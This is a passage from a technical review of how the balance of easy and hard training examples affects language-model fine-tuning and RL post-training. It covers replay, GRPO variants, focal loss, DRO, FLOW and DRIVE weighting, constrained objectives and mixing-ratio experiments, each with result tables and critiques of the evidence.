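| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with Liao and colleagues' method | 61.30 |
| GRPO with random solved problems | 62.40 |
| GRPO with random earlier problems | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | **64.06** |

ReMind raised the average by 3.81 points over plain GRPO, but reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems raised it by 2.67. Limiting the random review to solved problems gave a slightly smaller gain. Most of ReMind's gain therefore seems to come from returning to earlier problems of any kind, not from protecting solved ones in particular. GRPO scored 49.7% on the validation problems after two full passes through the training data, while ReMind reached 53.9% after one.

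The plain GRPO score comes from a single run, which may have been unlucky. That run scored 48.8% on the MathVision benchmark, where every other trained model in the main comparison scored at least 52.8%. Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.18, so ReMind's score is reliable, but the size of its advantage over plain GRPO is less certain. Adding ReMind to VCRL, a stronger method that already selects problems by difficulty, raised the average by only 1.54 points.

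The training set contained only problems that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, had failed in all four attempts. Plain GRPO on this set still raised the average by 2.37 points, which is evidence against the idea that training on hard problems generally makes a model worse. But this wasn't strictly hard-only training, because the 8B model being trained could already solve some of the problems.

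To see which problems benefited, the team sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems and grouped the problems by the base model's pass rate. The last two columns show the share of problems on which a trained model scored below the base model.

| Base pass rate | Problems | Base accuracy | GRPO accuracy | ReMind accuracy | Worse after GRPO | Worse after ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
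| 0% | 240 | 0% | **10.1%** | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | **47.9%** | 24.1% | **16.8%** |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | **68.9%** | 20.0% | **16.0%** |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | **76.3%** | 21.8% | **14.5%** |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | **90.2%** | 16.3% | **9.3%** |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | **88.3%** | 21.1% | **18.4%** |
| Over 90% | 87 | **98.1%** | 97.8% | **98.1%** | **12.6%** | 13.8% |

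ReMind made no real difference to regressions in the easiest group, where twelve problems got worse with it and eleven without it. Plain GRPO had lowered average accuracy in this group by only 0.3 points, so there was little to repair. ReMind helped most on problems that the base model solved between 30% and 70% of the time.

The model gets some problems wrong again after they leave the queue. When the team retested problems that had left by update 200, 11.5% no longer had all 16 rollouts correct, compared with 15.3% of the same problems under plain GRPO. If every problem had the same pass rate, these figures would correspond to pass rates of about 99.2% and 99.0%, so the difference in accuracy is small.

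Liao's method adds a penalty when an update changes the model's answers to a just-solved problem by more than a set margin, but it doesn't return solved problems to training. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) proposes an approach closer to ReMind's, which keeps solved problems in a separate pool and occasionally trains on a small random batch from it.

### Replay in supervised fine-tuning

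In SFT, a solved example still gives a gradient, because the model never assigns its target text a probability of exactly 1. Replayed examples can therefore hold the model in place before it makes a mistake. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a replay term to the loss on new data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the replay term, which can be the ordinary SFT loss on old text or the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on that text. The KL divergence penalises any change in the predictions.

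The model can generate its own examples of earlier tasks for replay. In a small test, Marek's team trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply. When the team had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task and included them in training, accuracy on the earlier tasks did not drop.

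They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For replay, they had the original model generate text from only the start-of-text marker. Applying the KL penalty to this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data, but using the ordinary SFT loss on that data caused more forgetting than no replay.

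Marek and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss trains the model to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only penalizes it for changing its old predictions. If so, a developer who adds easy problems to a hard set should use the model's own correct answers as targets.

Replay works less well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek's team fine-tuned small models on Spanish text after pretraining them mostly on English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, however strong the penalty was.

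A small amount of replay can be enough. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh next trained both on everyday instructions with no mathematics.

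After 60 updates at the original learning rate, the copy trained on repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other. When two of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) were replayed from its original mathematics solutions, the extra loss was only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment without replay, a higher learning rate cut accuracy to 59.3% after 20 updates. Sheikh didn't test replay at that rate.

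Repeated text caused the fragility, because a third copy that saw a new solution each time it returned to a problem was unharmed. Filtering for hard problems leaves fewer examples, and developers often compensate by repeating them. Sheikh notes that the *s1* model described at the start was trained on its 1,000 examples five times.

The lost ability was also easy to recover. One update on new mathematics solutions raised the accuracy of the model that had fallen to 59.3% back to 84.7%, and five updates recovered almost all of the loss. If hard-only training suppresses easy skills in the same way, a short final round on easy problems might restore them. Neither Sheikh nor Marek's team tested this, because neither trained on hard problems while replaying easy ones.

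### Whether easy problems keep answers short

A model can also keep its accuracy on easy problems but use far more text to answer them. *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) argues that dropping easy problems from training causes this. Hard problems need long solutions, so a model trained only on them may learn to associate length with reward. Moderately easy problems would counteract this by rewarding short answers.

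They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO on a set weighted towards moderately easy problems, removing only those it had solved in all 16 attempts. They then trained it on harder problems, with the same limit of 16,000 tokens per answer in both stages. The table compares the original model with the final one, tested with a limit of 42,000 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
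|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | **73.3%** | 70.0% | 21,090 | **9,368** |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6% | **47.4%** | 29,642 | **11,612** |
| MATH-500 | **97.6%** | 95.2% | 5,466 | **3,162** |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.2% | **70.2%** | 8,882 | **6,290** |
| GSM-Plus | **89.1%** | 89.0% | **1,792** | 1,893 |
| IFEval | 38.6% | **39.5%** | 2,074 | **1,950** |

Across the six tests, average length fell by half, from 11,491 tokens to 5,712. Accuracy on AIME25 was about the same, differing by one problem out of 30. After the first stage alone, the model scored 60.0% on AIME25, solving four fewer problems than the original model.

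Bounhar and colleagues did not train a matched model on only hard problems. They compare their model with the untouched original, so the experiment can't show that the easy problems shortened the answers. The token limit is an obvious alternative explanation. Early in training, it cut off more than 15% of answers, and an answer without a final result earns no reward. Training only on hard problems under the same limit would also have strongly favored shorter answers.

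Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, an easy problem teaches the model to write shorter answers only if its correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones. A length limit creates this difference if it makes the longest answers fail. Without such a limit, easy problems might do little to shorten answers. A fair way to test whether easy problems shorten answers would be to train two models with the same length limit and number of updates, and include moderately easy problems in only one of the training sets.

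Answers got shorter mostly on harder tests. On GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school problems, they became about 6% longer. Responses also shrank in the earlier geometry run, so training on hard problems doesn't always lead to longer answers.

### Wasted tokens and lost accuracy

Long answers to simple questions mostly waste computing time without making the model less accurate. For *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a set of easy questions, such as how many centimetres are in a one-metre steel rod. They had Llama-4-Maverick write questions with answers, kept only the questions it then answered correctly eight times out of eight, and added problems from the two easiest levels of MATH.

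Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on these questions without writing out its reasoning and 98.1% with it, using an average of 1,588 more tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning raised accuracy from 89.0% to 93.8% and used 1,519 tokens. Long reasoning helped slightly, but much of it was probably unnecessary, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.1% with only 154 reasoning tokens. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on hard problems made any of them wordier.

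Extra reasoning can still make individual answers wrong. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, stopped models after each reasoning step and made them answer immediately. Once a model has reached the right answer, they call further reasoning verbose if the model keeps that answer and harmful if it ends with a wrong one.

AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, was the benchmark on which five vision-language models scored highest. On 3.9% to 7.8% of its questions, the models reached the right answer while reasoning but then changed to a wrong one. Reasoning also corrected other answers, and all five models were 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate with full reasoning than when they answered immediately. On another benchmark, VMCBench, one of the five did slightly worse with reasoning (75.1% against 75.7%).

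The measured rate of harmful reasoning is probably an overestimate because it counts lucky guesses. A model that changes its answer several times may give the right one by chance along the way, especially on multiple-choice questions. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, since the rate was higher on questions without answer options (24%) than on those with them (11%).

Making answers shorter doesn't necessarily fix this. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping the reasoning early cut verbose reasoning by up to half but didn't reduce the harmful kind. A developer who adds easy problems to shorten answers could therefore save tokens without making the model more accurate on simple questions.

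## Objectives that weight easy and hard examples differently

Filtering and replay both change which examples enter a batch. A developer can instead keep every example and multiply its loss ℓ by a weight *w*:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning weights all examples equally, while hard-only training gives easy examples a weight of zero. Most published alternatives favour hard examples to some degree, so they carry a milder version of the same risk to performance on easy ones. The coefficient in TRADES instead balances two loss terms for the same image.

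### Focal loss, CVaR and worst-group training

Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed focal loss for object detection, where a model checks about 100,000 locations in each image and only a few contain an object. As Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) explain in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, the many easy empty locations can swamp the rest. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, focal loss is

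$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 2, the value that worked best in the paper's experiments, an example at *p* = 0.9 has a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while an example at *p* = 0.5 or below keeps at least a quarter of its loss.

The effect of focal loss depends on the number of easy examples. Suppose an image has 100,000 empty locations at *p* = 0.9 and 100 objects at *p* = 0.1. The empty locations supply 98% of the ordinary loss and still supply 36% of the focal loss. In a fine-tuning set with equal numbers of easy and hard examples at these same probabilities, the easy examples would supply 4% of the ordinary loss and less than 0.1% of the focal loss, which is close to training only on hard examples.

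Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest. At α = 10%, the tenth of examples with the highest loss get ten times their usual weight, and the rest get zero. CVaR selects this tenth again at every step, unlike a filter applied once before training, so an easy example returns to training only if its loss rises into the highest tenth.

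Worst-group training applies the worst-case objective described earlier to groups *g* that a developer defines beforehand:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(\theta)\big]$$

If the groups are difficulty levels, training therefore starts on the hardest one alone.

### Two opposite exponential weights

All these objectives are related to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data within some limit. CVaR is the version in which no example may count more than 1/α times its usual amount. Another version allows any weights but subtracts a penalty for uneven ones. For a fixed model, the least favourable weights solve

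$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i - T\sum_i w_i\log w_i\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i w_i=1$$

The second term is largest when all the weights are equal, and the temperature *T* sets its importance. To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each weight and set it to zero, using a constant ν to make the weights sum to one:

$$\ell_i - T(\log w_i+1)-\nu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

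A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a very low one puts almost everything on the single worst example.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, reverse this. Their method, FLOW, looks for weights that make the base model's average loss small while staying fairly even:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta_0) + T\sum_i w_i\log w_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i\propto e^{-\ell_i(\theta_0)/T}$$

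Here θ₀ denotes the base model's weights. FLOW calculates each example's weight once, before training, whereas DRO recalculates it as the model changes. Sanyal and colleagues set *T* to the median loss, which leaves nothing to tune.

The table applies both formulas to three examples, with *T* = 1.

| Loss | Equal weights | DRO | FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 5% | **66%** |
| 1.0 | 33% | 11% | 30% |
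| 3.0 | 33% | **84%** | 4% |
| Hardest example's share of the weighted loss | 71% | 95% | 22% |

The last row shows that even with equal weights, the hard example contributes more to the total because its loss is so much larger. Under DRO, it contributes nearly all of the total. Under FLOW, the easy and hard examples contribute about equally, so FLOW is less extreme than its weights alone suggest.

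### What happens to wrong labels

The objectives differ in how heavily they weight mislabelled examples, which have some of the highest losses. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 95% on every example, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The next table shows what share of the total weight each objective gives to the mislabelled examples.

| Objective | Weight before scaling | Weight on wrong labels |
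|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | (1−*p*)² | 88% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1/α in the worst tenth, otherwise 0 | 20% |
| DRO, *T* = 1 | exp(ℓ/*T*) | 28% |
| Worst-group | 1 in the worst group, otherwise 0 | Depends on the groups |
| FLOW, *T* = 1 | exp(−ℓ/*T*) | **0.1%** |

Worst-group training avoids this problem if wrong labels are equally common in every group. But when the groups are based on difficulty, wrong labels are concentrated in the hardest group.

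Zhai and colleagues saw the damage on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and another form of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 examples with the highest losses, both methods became accurate and stable. The removed examples surely included some that were hard but correctly labelled, so this result doesn't prove that bad data caused the problem. But when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods got much worse.

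Their remedy, DORO, drops a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On COMPAS, it improved accuracy and made training more stable. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes how it can fail when the model starts out close to the bad examples. Their losses are then low, so the method keeps them, drops good examples instead, and moves the model further in the wrong direction. Something similar could happen in fine-tuning if the wrong labels came from a model that makes the same mistakes as the base model.

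A softer approach is to reduce the weight of suspiciously high losses without dropping them. *ReSURE* (2025), a method for training on conversations, leaves an example's loss ℓ unchanged if it is below a threshold τ and otherwise multiplies it by exp(−(ℓ−τ)/τ). This weight is 0.37 when the loss is twice the threshold and 0.14 when it is three times the threshold. A minimum weight, set at the 5th percentile of the weights in the batch, ensures that the hardest examples still contribute to training. Setting the minimum at the 1st percentile penalised valid hard examples too much, while the 10th or 25th let more noise through.

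### When the weights stop mattering

Weights only change the result if the model can't fit every training example, because a model with zero loss on every example also minimises every weighted average of those losses. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested worst-group training on three tasks with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. They compared ordinary training with worst-group training, using a full run and a much shorter run of each.

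| Task | Run | Average, ordinary | Average, worst-group | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3% | **97.4%** | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Short | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | **86.0%** |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Full | **94.8%** | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Short | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | **88.3%** |
| MultiNLI (text) | Full | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
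| | Short | **82.8%** | 81.4% | 66.0% | **77.7%** |

After full training, the choice of objective made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. When training was short enough to stop the models from memorising their data, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group by 12 to 79 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by at most 3 points. The largest gain, on Waterbirds, is partly due to a weak baseline, because ordinary training did far worse on that group after short training than after full training.

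FLOW has a similar limit. Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear model whose old and new tasks have different exact solutions. These solutions differ most on the examples with high base-model loss, so giving those examples less weight slows the model's move from the old solution to the new one. But the new solution fits every example perfectly, whatever the weights, and the model still approaches it if training continues. In this analysis, FLOW delays forgetting but would not prevent it over long training.

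### What FLOW protects

Sanyal's team fine-tuned image models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on six smaller datasets. They also fine-tuned two language models on 395,000 mathematics examples. In the table, "earlier abilities" means ImageNet accuracy for the image model and the average score on tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding for the language models. "New task" means the average over the six datasets for the image model and the GSM8K score for the language models. The drift penalty is a competing method that penalises changes to the model's weights.

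| Model | Training | Earlier abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | **69.8%** | – |
| | Standard | 19.6% | **89.1%** |
| | Drift penalty | 34.8% | 88.1% |
| | FLOW | 65.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | **45.1%** | 24.5% |
| | Standard | 39.2% | **63.4%** |
| | Drift penalty | 43.4% | 62.9% |
| | FLOW | 44.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | **48.9%** | 26.0% |
| | Standard | 37.9% | **67.0%** |
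| | Drift penalty | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| | FLOW | 47.4% | 65.6% |

On ResNet-18, FLOW prevented most of the forgetting but scored 5 points lower on the new datasets. On Gemma, it scored 5.4 points higher than standard fine-tuning on earlier abilities and only 0.8 points lower on GSM8K. Most of the 5.4-point advantage came from coding, where the difference was 10 points.

The loss in accuracy may be larger than this. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran FLOW on the same Gemma model and mathematics data, averaging five runs. FLOW kept 5.0 points more of the model's earlier abilities but lost 3.6 points on GSM8K.

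ImageNet and coding tests measure what the model knew from pretraining, not how well it handles easy examples of the new task, and neither team split its GSM8K results by difficulty. FLOW should help with easy new examples, since it gives them most of the weight, but it will probably do worse on the hard ones. Liu's DRIVE team found that, on image datasets, FLOW did poorly on the tenth of examples with the highest base-model loss. FLOW also can't bring back examples that a filter has already removed, so on a hard-only set it would just favour the least hard ones.

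### Moving between the two weights

*DRIVE* combines the two opposite weights in one formula. Leaving out a term that rewards varied examples, the weight is

$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{-a\,\ell_i(\theta_0)+(1-a)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{T}\right)$$

At *a* = 1 this is FLOW, and at *a* = 0 it is DRO. DRIVE (Liu et al.) normally lowers *a* from 1 to 0 during training, so training first emphasizes examples the model already handles well, then those it gets wrong. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the variety term included in the last three rows.

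| Training | Earlier abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| Standard | 49.5% | 76.9% |
| FLOW-type weights (*a* = 1) | **58.4%** | 73.2% |
| DRO-type weights (*a* = 0) | 52.2% | **79.8%** |
| From FLOW-type to DRO-type | 57.5% | 77.0% |

The last row looks like the best compromise, with GSM8K accuracy as high as after standard training and almost no forgetting.

The DRO row is more surprising because this model forgot less than the one with equal weights. Favouring high losses should increase forgetting, as Sanyal and colleagues argue. The same happened with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where ImageNet accuracy was 61.8% with DRO-type weights and 30.0% after standard training. The variety term, or some other difference in training, must be reducing the forgetting. A clean test would change only *a* and leave out the variety term.

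### Hard-weighted training of language models

Tests of DRO in language-model training have had mixed results. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, report some of the largest gains. They sorted problems into ten bins by the model's recent success on them, updated the bins during training, and multiplied each problem's GRPO advantages by a weight that grew exponentially with its bin's average loss. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.6% under plain GRPO to 63.2% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and from 73.5% to 76.2% with the 8-billion-parameter one. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which may inflate them all.

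The weight moved towards hard problems that the model could already solve occasionally, so this was far from hard-only training. The bins measure how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, and the problems that gained weight were in the 60% to 90% range, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 11% to 25% on a single attempt. The loss used to set the weights is also an odd measure of difficulty. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so before an update the main part of the loss is zero for every problem, whether or not the model solved it. The rest is mostly a penalty for having moved away from the base model.

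*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) adapts focal loss to GRPO by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − pass rate)^γ. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, and single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved. The method risks harming performance on easy problems because it weakens the correction when a model starts making mistakes on problems it used to solve. If seven of eight rollouts are right, the wrong one normally has an advantage of −2.65, but at γ = 1 the focal factor shrinks this to −0.33, an eighth of its size. The success rate in 256 attempts, like pass@128 earlier, would hardly reflect such mistakes.

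A developer can also change the weights accidentally by leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A problem with a 95% pass rate then gets 44% of the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, according to the formula in *DARO* (2025). *DARO* warns that concentrating on medium-difficulty problems in this way risks making the model forget simple ones.

Two other papers report gains from DRO when models learn from human feedback. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) gave more weight to difficult segments within each response and reported gains of 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) found that robust training made reward models more accurate on average, most clearly on tasks such as reasoning, and also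 improved the language models' performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, found no such benefit. They trained a small reward model, on top of fixed text representations, to predict which of two responses people found more helpful, then tested it on judgements of harmlessness. The error rate was 49.0% with equal weights and 49.2% with exponential DRO weights, both close to chance. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced it to 38.8%. One likely reason is that reweighting can only emphasise examples already in the data, so it can't help if no subset of the helpfulness judgements resembles the harmlessness test.

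There is also good evidence for weighting in the other direction. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual SFT loss on each token, −log *p*, with −*p*, whose gradient is *p* times the ordinary one. This factor is FLOW's weight at *T* = 1, applied to single tokens and recalculated as the model learns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.2% on five tests before training. After training on worked mathematics solutions, it averaged 22.7% with the ordinary loss and 36.5% with −*p*. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%.

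The advantage disappeared on tasks where the base model was weaker. On medical questions, where it gave target tokens an average probability of about 50%, the two losses did equally well. On puzzles unlike anything in pretraining, where the average was about 1%, the ordinary loss did clearly better. At that probability, weighting by *p* cuts the gradient about a hundredfold, so the model barely learns. For a weak model, the low-probability tokens are the content of the task, rather than mostly quirks of wording as they may be for a strong model.

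### Penalties for moving away from the base model

Instead of changing the weights on examples, a developer can penalise the distance between the fine-tuned model and the base model. The simplest version adds the squared change in the model's parameters:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

In Sanyal's language-model results, this method did about as well as FLOW. On Llama, it kept 1.2 points less of the earlier abilities but scored 1.3 points more on GSM8K. It did much worse on ResNet-18, perhaps because the penalty was too weak for that model. The penalty's strength clearly matters, since the same method on Gemma scored 58.5% on GSM8K in the DRIVE experiments and 62.9% in Sanyal's, while the DRIVE run kept more of the earlier abilities.

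This penalty applies equally to every parameter, although some matter far more for easy examples than others. The KL penalty used in replay acts on the model's predictions instead. Panaganti and colleagues include one in their loss, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* uses one alongside DRO weights to stop the model from refusing safe prompts.

A KL penalty calculated only on hard training prompts limits changes on those prompts, including the changes that training is supposed to make, and protects easy ones only indirectly. Calculating the penalty on easy prompts, as in replay, directly limits changes on the prompts where the damage would occur.

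### A floor on easy performance

None of these coefficients tells a developer how much easy performance the model will lose. It is possible to set that limit directly, by minimising hard risk while allowing easy risk to rise by at most ε above the base model's:

$$\min_\theta\;R_{\text{hard}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{easy}}(\theta)\le R_{\text{easy}}(\theta_0)+\varepsilon$$

The worst-case objective offers no such guarantee. In the earlier invented example, it favoured Model A, whose 20% error on easy examples would exceed a 10% ceiling.

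The standard way to train under such a limit is to add a multiplier μ, which is never negative:

$$R_{\text{hard}}(\theta)+\mu\,\big[R_{\text{easy}}(\theta)-R_{\text{easy}}(\theta_0)-\varepsilon\big]$$

Each training step updates the model to lower this total. After each step, μ rises if easy risk is over the limit and falls if it is under, in proportion to the gap, so the method is in effect a weighted mixture whose weights adjust during training. For example, suppose the base model's easy loss is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, so the limit is 0.15. If easy loss climbs to 0.40 and the step size for μ is 2, then μ goes from 0 to 0.5, and easy examples get a third of the total weight. If easy loss then drops to 0.12, μ falls to 0.44.

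In a second method, Panaganti and colleagues used the same kind of multiplier to keep the average at four rollouts per problem while shifting rollouts from easy problems to harder ones. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 73.5% to 77.9%. The multiplier enforced a limit on compute, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work in RLVR but not that it would protect accuracy on easy problems.

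A floor can make training unstable when small changes in weight cause large changes in the model. In the two-feature example, the best rule gets either 80% or 100% of easy cases right. With a floor of 70%, training would settle on the 80% rule, but with a floor of 90%, the multiplier could keep rising and falling, making the model alternate between the two rules.

A model can also satisfy the limit by memorising the easy examples it trains on, and still get worse at new ones. Similarly, Sagawa's models fitted the training examples from their smallest groups perfectly but failed on test examples from those groups. The developer can avoid this by updating μ using easy examples kept out of training, but then needs another set for the final test.

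## Choosing the share of easy and hard examples and checking the result

The most direct way to choose a mixing ratio is to train several models that differ only in that ratio. Liao and Melero (2026) did this in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* for a translation model that has to follow a glossary. Without a glossary, a model may translate "pull request" into Spanish as *solicitud de extracción*, although Spanish-speaking programmers use the English term.

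They had an earlier release of their model translate medical texts without a glossary. They called a text easy if the translation already contained every required term, and hard if it missed at least one. They then trained six models from the same starting point, each on 76,000 glossary examples with a different share of hard ones, plus the same 682,431 examples of other translation and editing work. The test had 1,589 terms to translate from English into three languages. The table shows the percentage of terms translated as prescribed and chrF, a measure of general translation quality.

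| Hard share | German | Spanish | Russian | All terms | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 66.5 |
| 25% | 90.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 86.7 | **67.4** |
| 50% | 91.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 67.0 |
| Random draw (about 52%) | **93.0** | 88.3 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| 75% | **93.0** | 89.9 | 84.3 | 89.2 | **67.4** |
| 100% | 92.3 | **90.9** | **86.2** | **89.9** | 67.2 |

Training only on hard examples gave the best overall accuracy, 11.2 points above training only on easy ones, and general quality did not fall. A mix with 25% hard examples gave 71% of that gain. For German, a mix with 75% hard examples beat hard-only data by 0.7 points, or about four terms if each language made up a third of the test.

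Each row is a single training run. The 50% mixture and the random draw had almost the same share of hard examples, yet their scores differ by 2.2 points, which shows how much runs can vary. Liao and Melero report that hard-only data beat the random draw by 1.3 points (p = 0.003), but their significance test accounts only for the choice of test sentences, not for variation between training runs. That variation could explain the order of the top three rows, but the rise from 0% to 100% is far too large for it to explain.

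A small share of hard data has also been effective outside language. *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) trained networks to predict fluid flow, and replacing 10% of the easier examples with hard ones recovered most of the benefit of using all hard data. But the effect varied greatly between networks. In the setting with several obstacles, replacing 10% cut one network's error by about 96% and two others' by only about 6%.

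### Why hard-only data did no visible harm here

Liao and Melero suggest that hard examples produce the gain by teaching the model to read the glossary, because its default choice would be wrong. The reasons below for the lack of harm are inferences that the experiment did not test.

The glossary examples made up a tenth of the training data. The rest was ordinary translation and editing, identical in every run. It probably helped preserve general skills, much as replay does. The hard texts also contained plenty of easy terms, since a text counted as hard if even one term was missed. In the data for the released model, documents from this source had a median of 83 glossary entries.

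The rule the model had to learn, copying the glossary, also works at every difficulty. It gives the right answer whether or not the model's default agrees with the glossary, so training doesn't reward the kind of reversed shortcut described earlier. Results could be quite different for a task without such a rule.

Liao and Melero don't report accuracy separately for terms the model already translated correctly, so the average could hide a small loss on those terms.

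### Mixing different kinds of failure

The mixture of mild and severe failures matters even when the model got every training example wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tried ten mixtures of the model's mild, middle and worst failures, on both the word problems described earlier and FinChain, a set of financial calculations. These are the FinChain results.

| Training data | Full test | Mildest failures | Middle failures | Worst failures |
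|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mildest only | 60.1% | 68.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% |
| Worst only | 64.6% | 46.9% | **55.6%** | **63.6%** |
| Random sample of all three | 69.9% | 68.5% | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| 20% mildest, 30% middle, 50% worst | **72.1%** | **69.1%** | 52.5% | 60.5% |

A model trained only on the worst failures solved 76 of the 162 mildest ones, while a model trained on the 20/30/50 mixture solved 112. The mixture-trained model solved just five fewer of the worst failures.

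The same mixture also scored highest on the word problems, at 88.2%, compared with 86.2% for a random sample and 83.0% for the worst failures alone. Its lead over the random sample was about 20 problems on each test. Picking the best of ten mixtures after seeing the scores exaggerates this lead, but pure luck is less likely because the same mixture won on both tests. Most of the benefit came from mixing at all rather than from the exact proportions.

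### Changing the share during training

A curriculum changes the shares of easy and hard examples during training, usually shifting from easy to hard. The strictest kind finishes one difficulty level before starting the next, so it ends by training on only hard examples. Others phase out easy examples gradually or keep a fixed minimum of them throughout.

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, tested fading with GRPO. Their method, E2H Reasoner, sorts problems into *K* levels, usually four, and samples level *k* at update *t* of *T* in proportion to

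$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-(k-1))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=(K-1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

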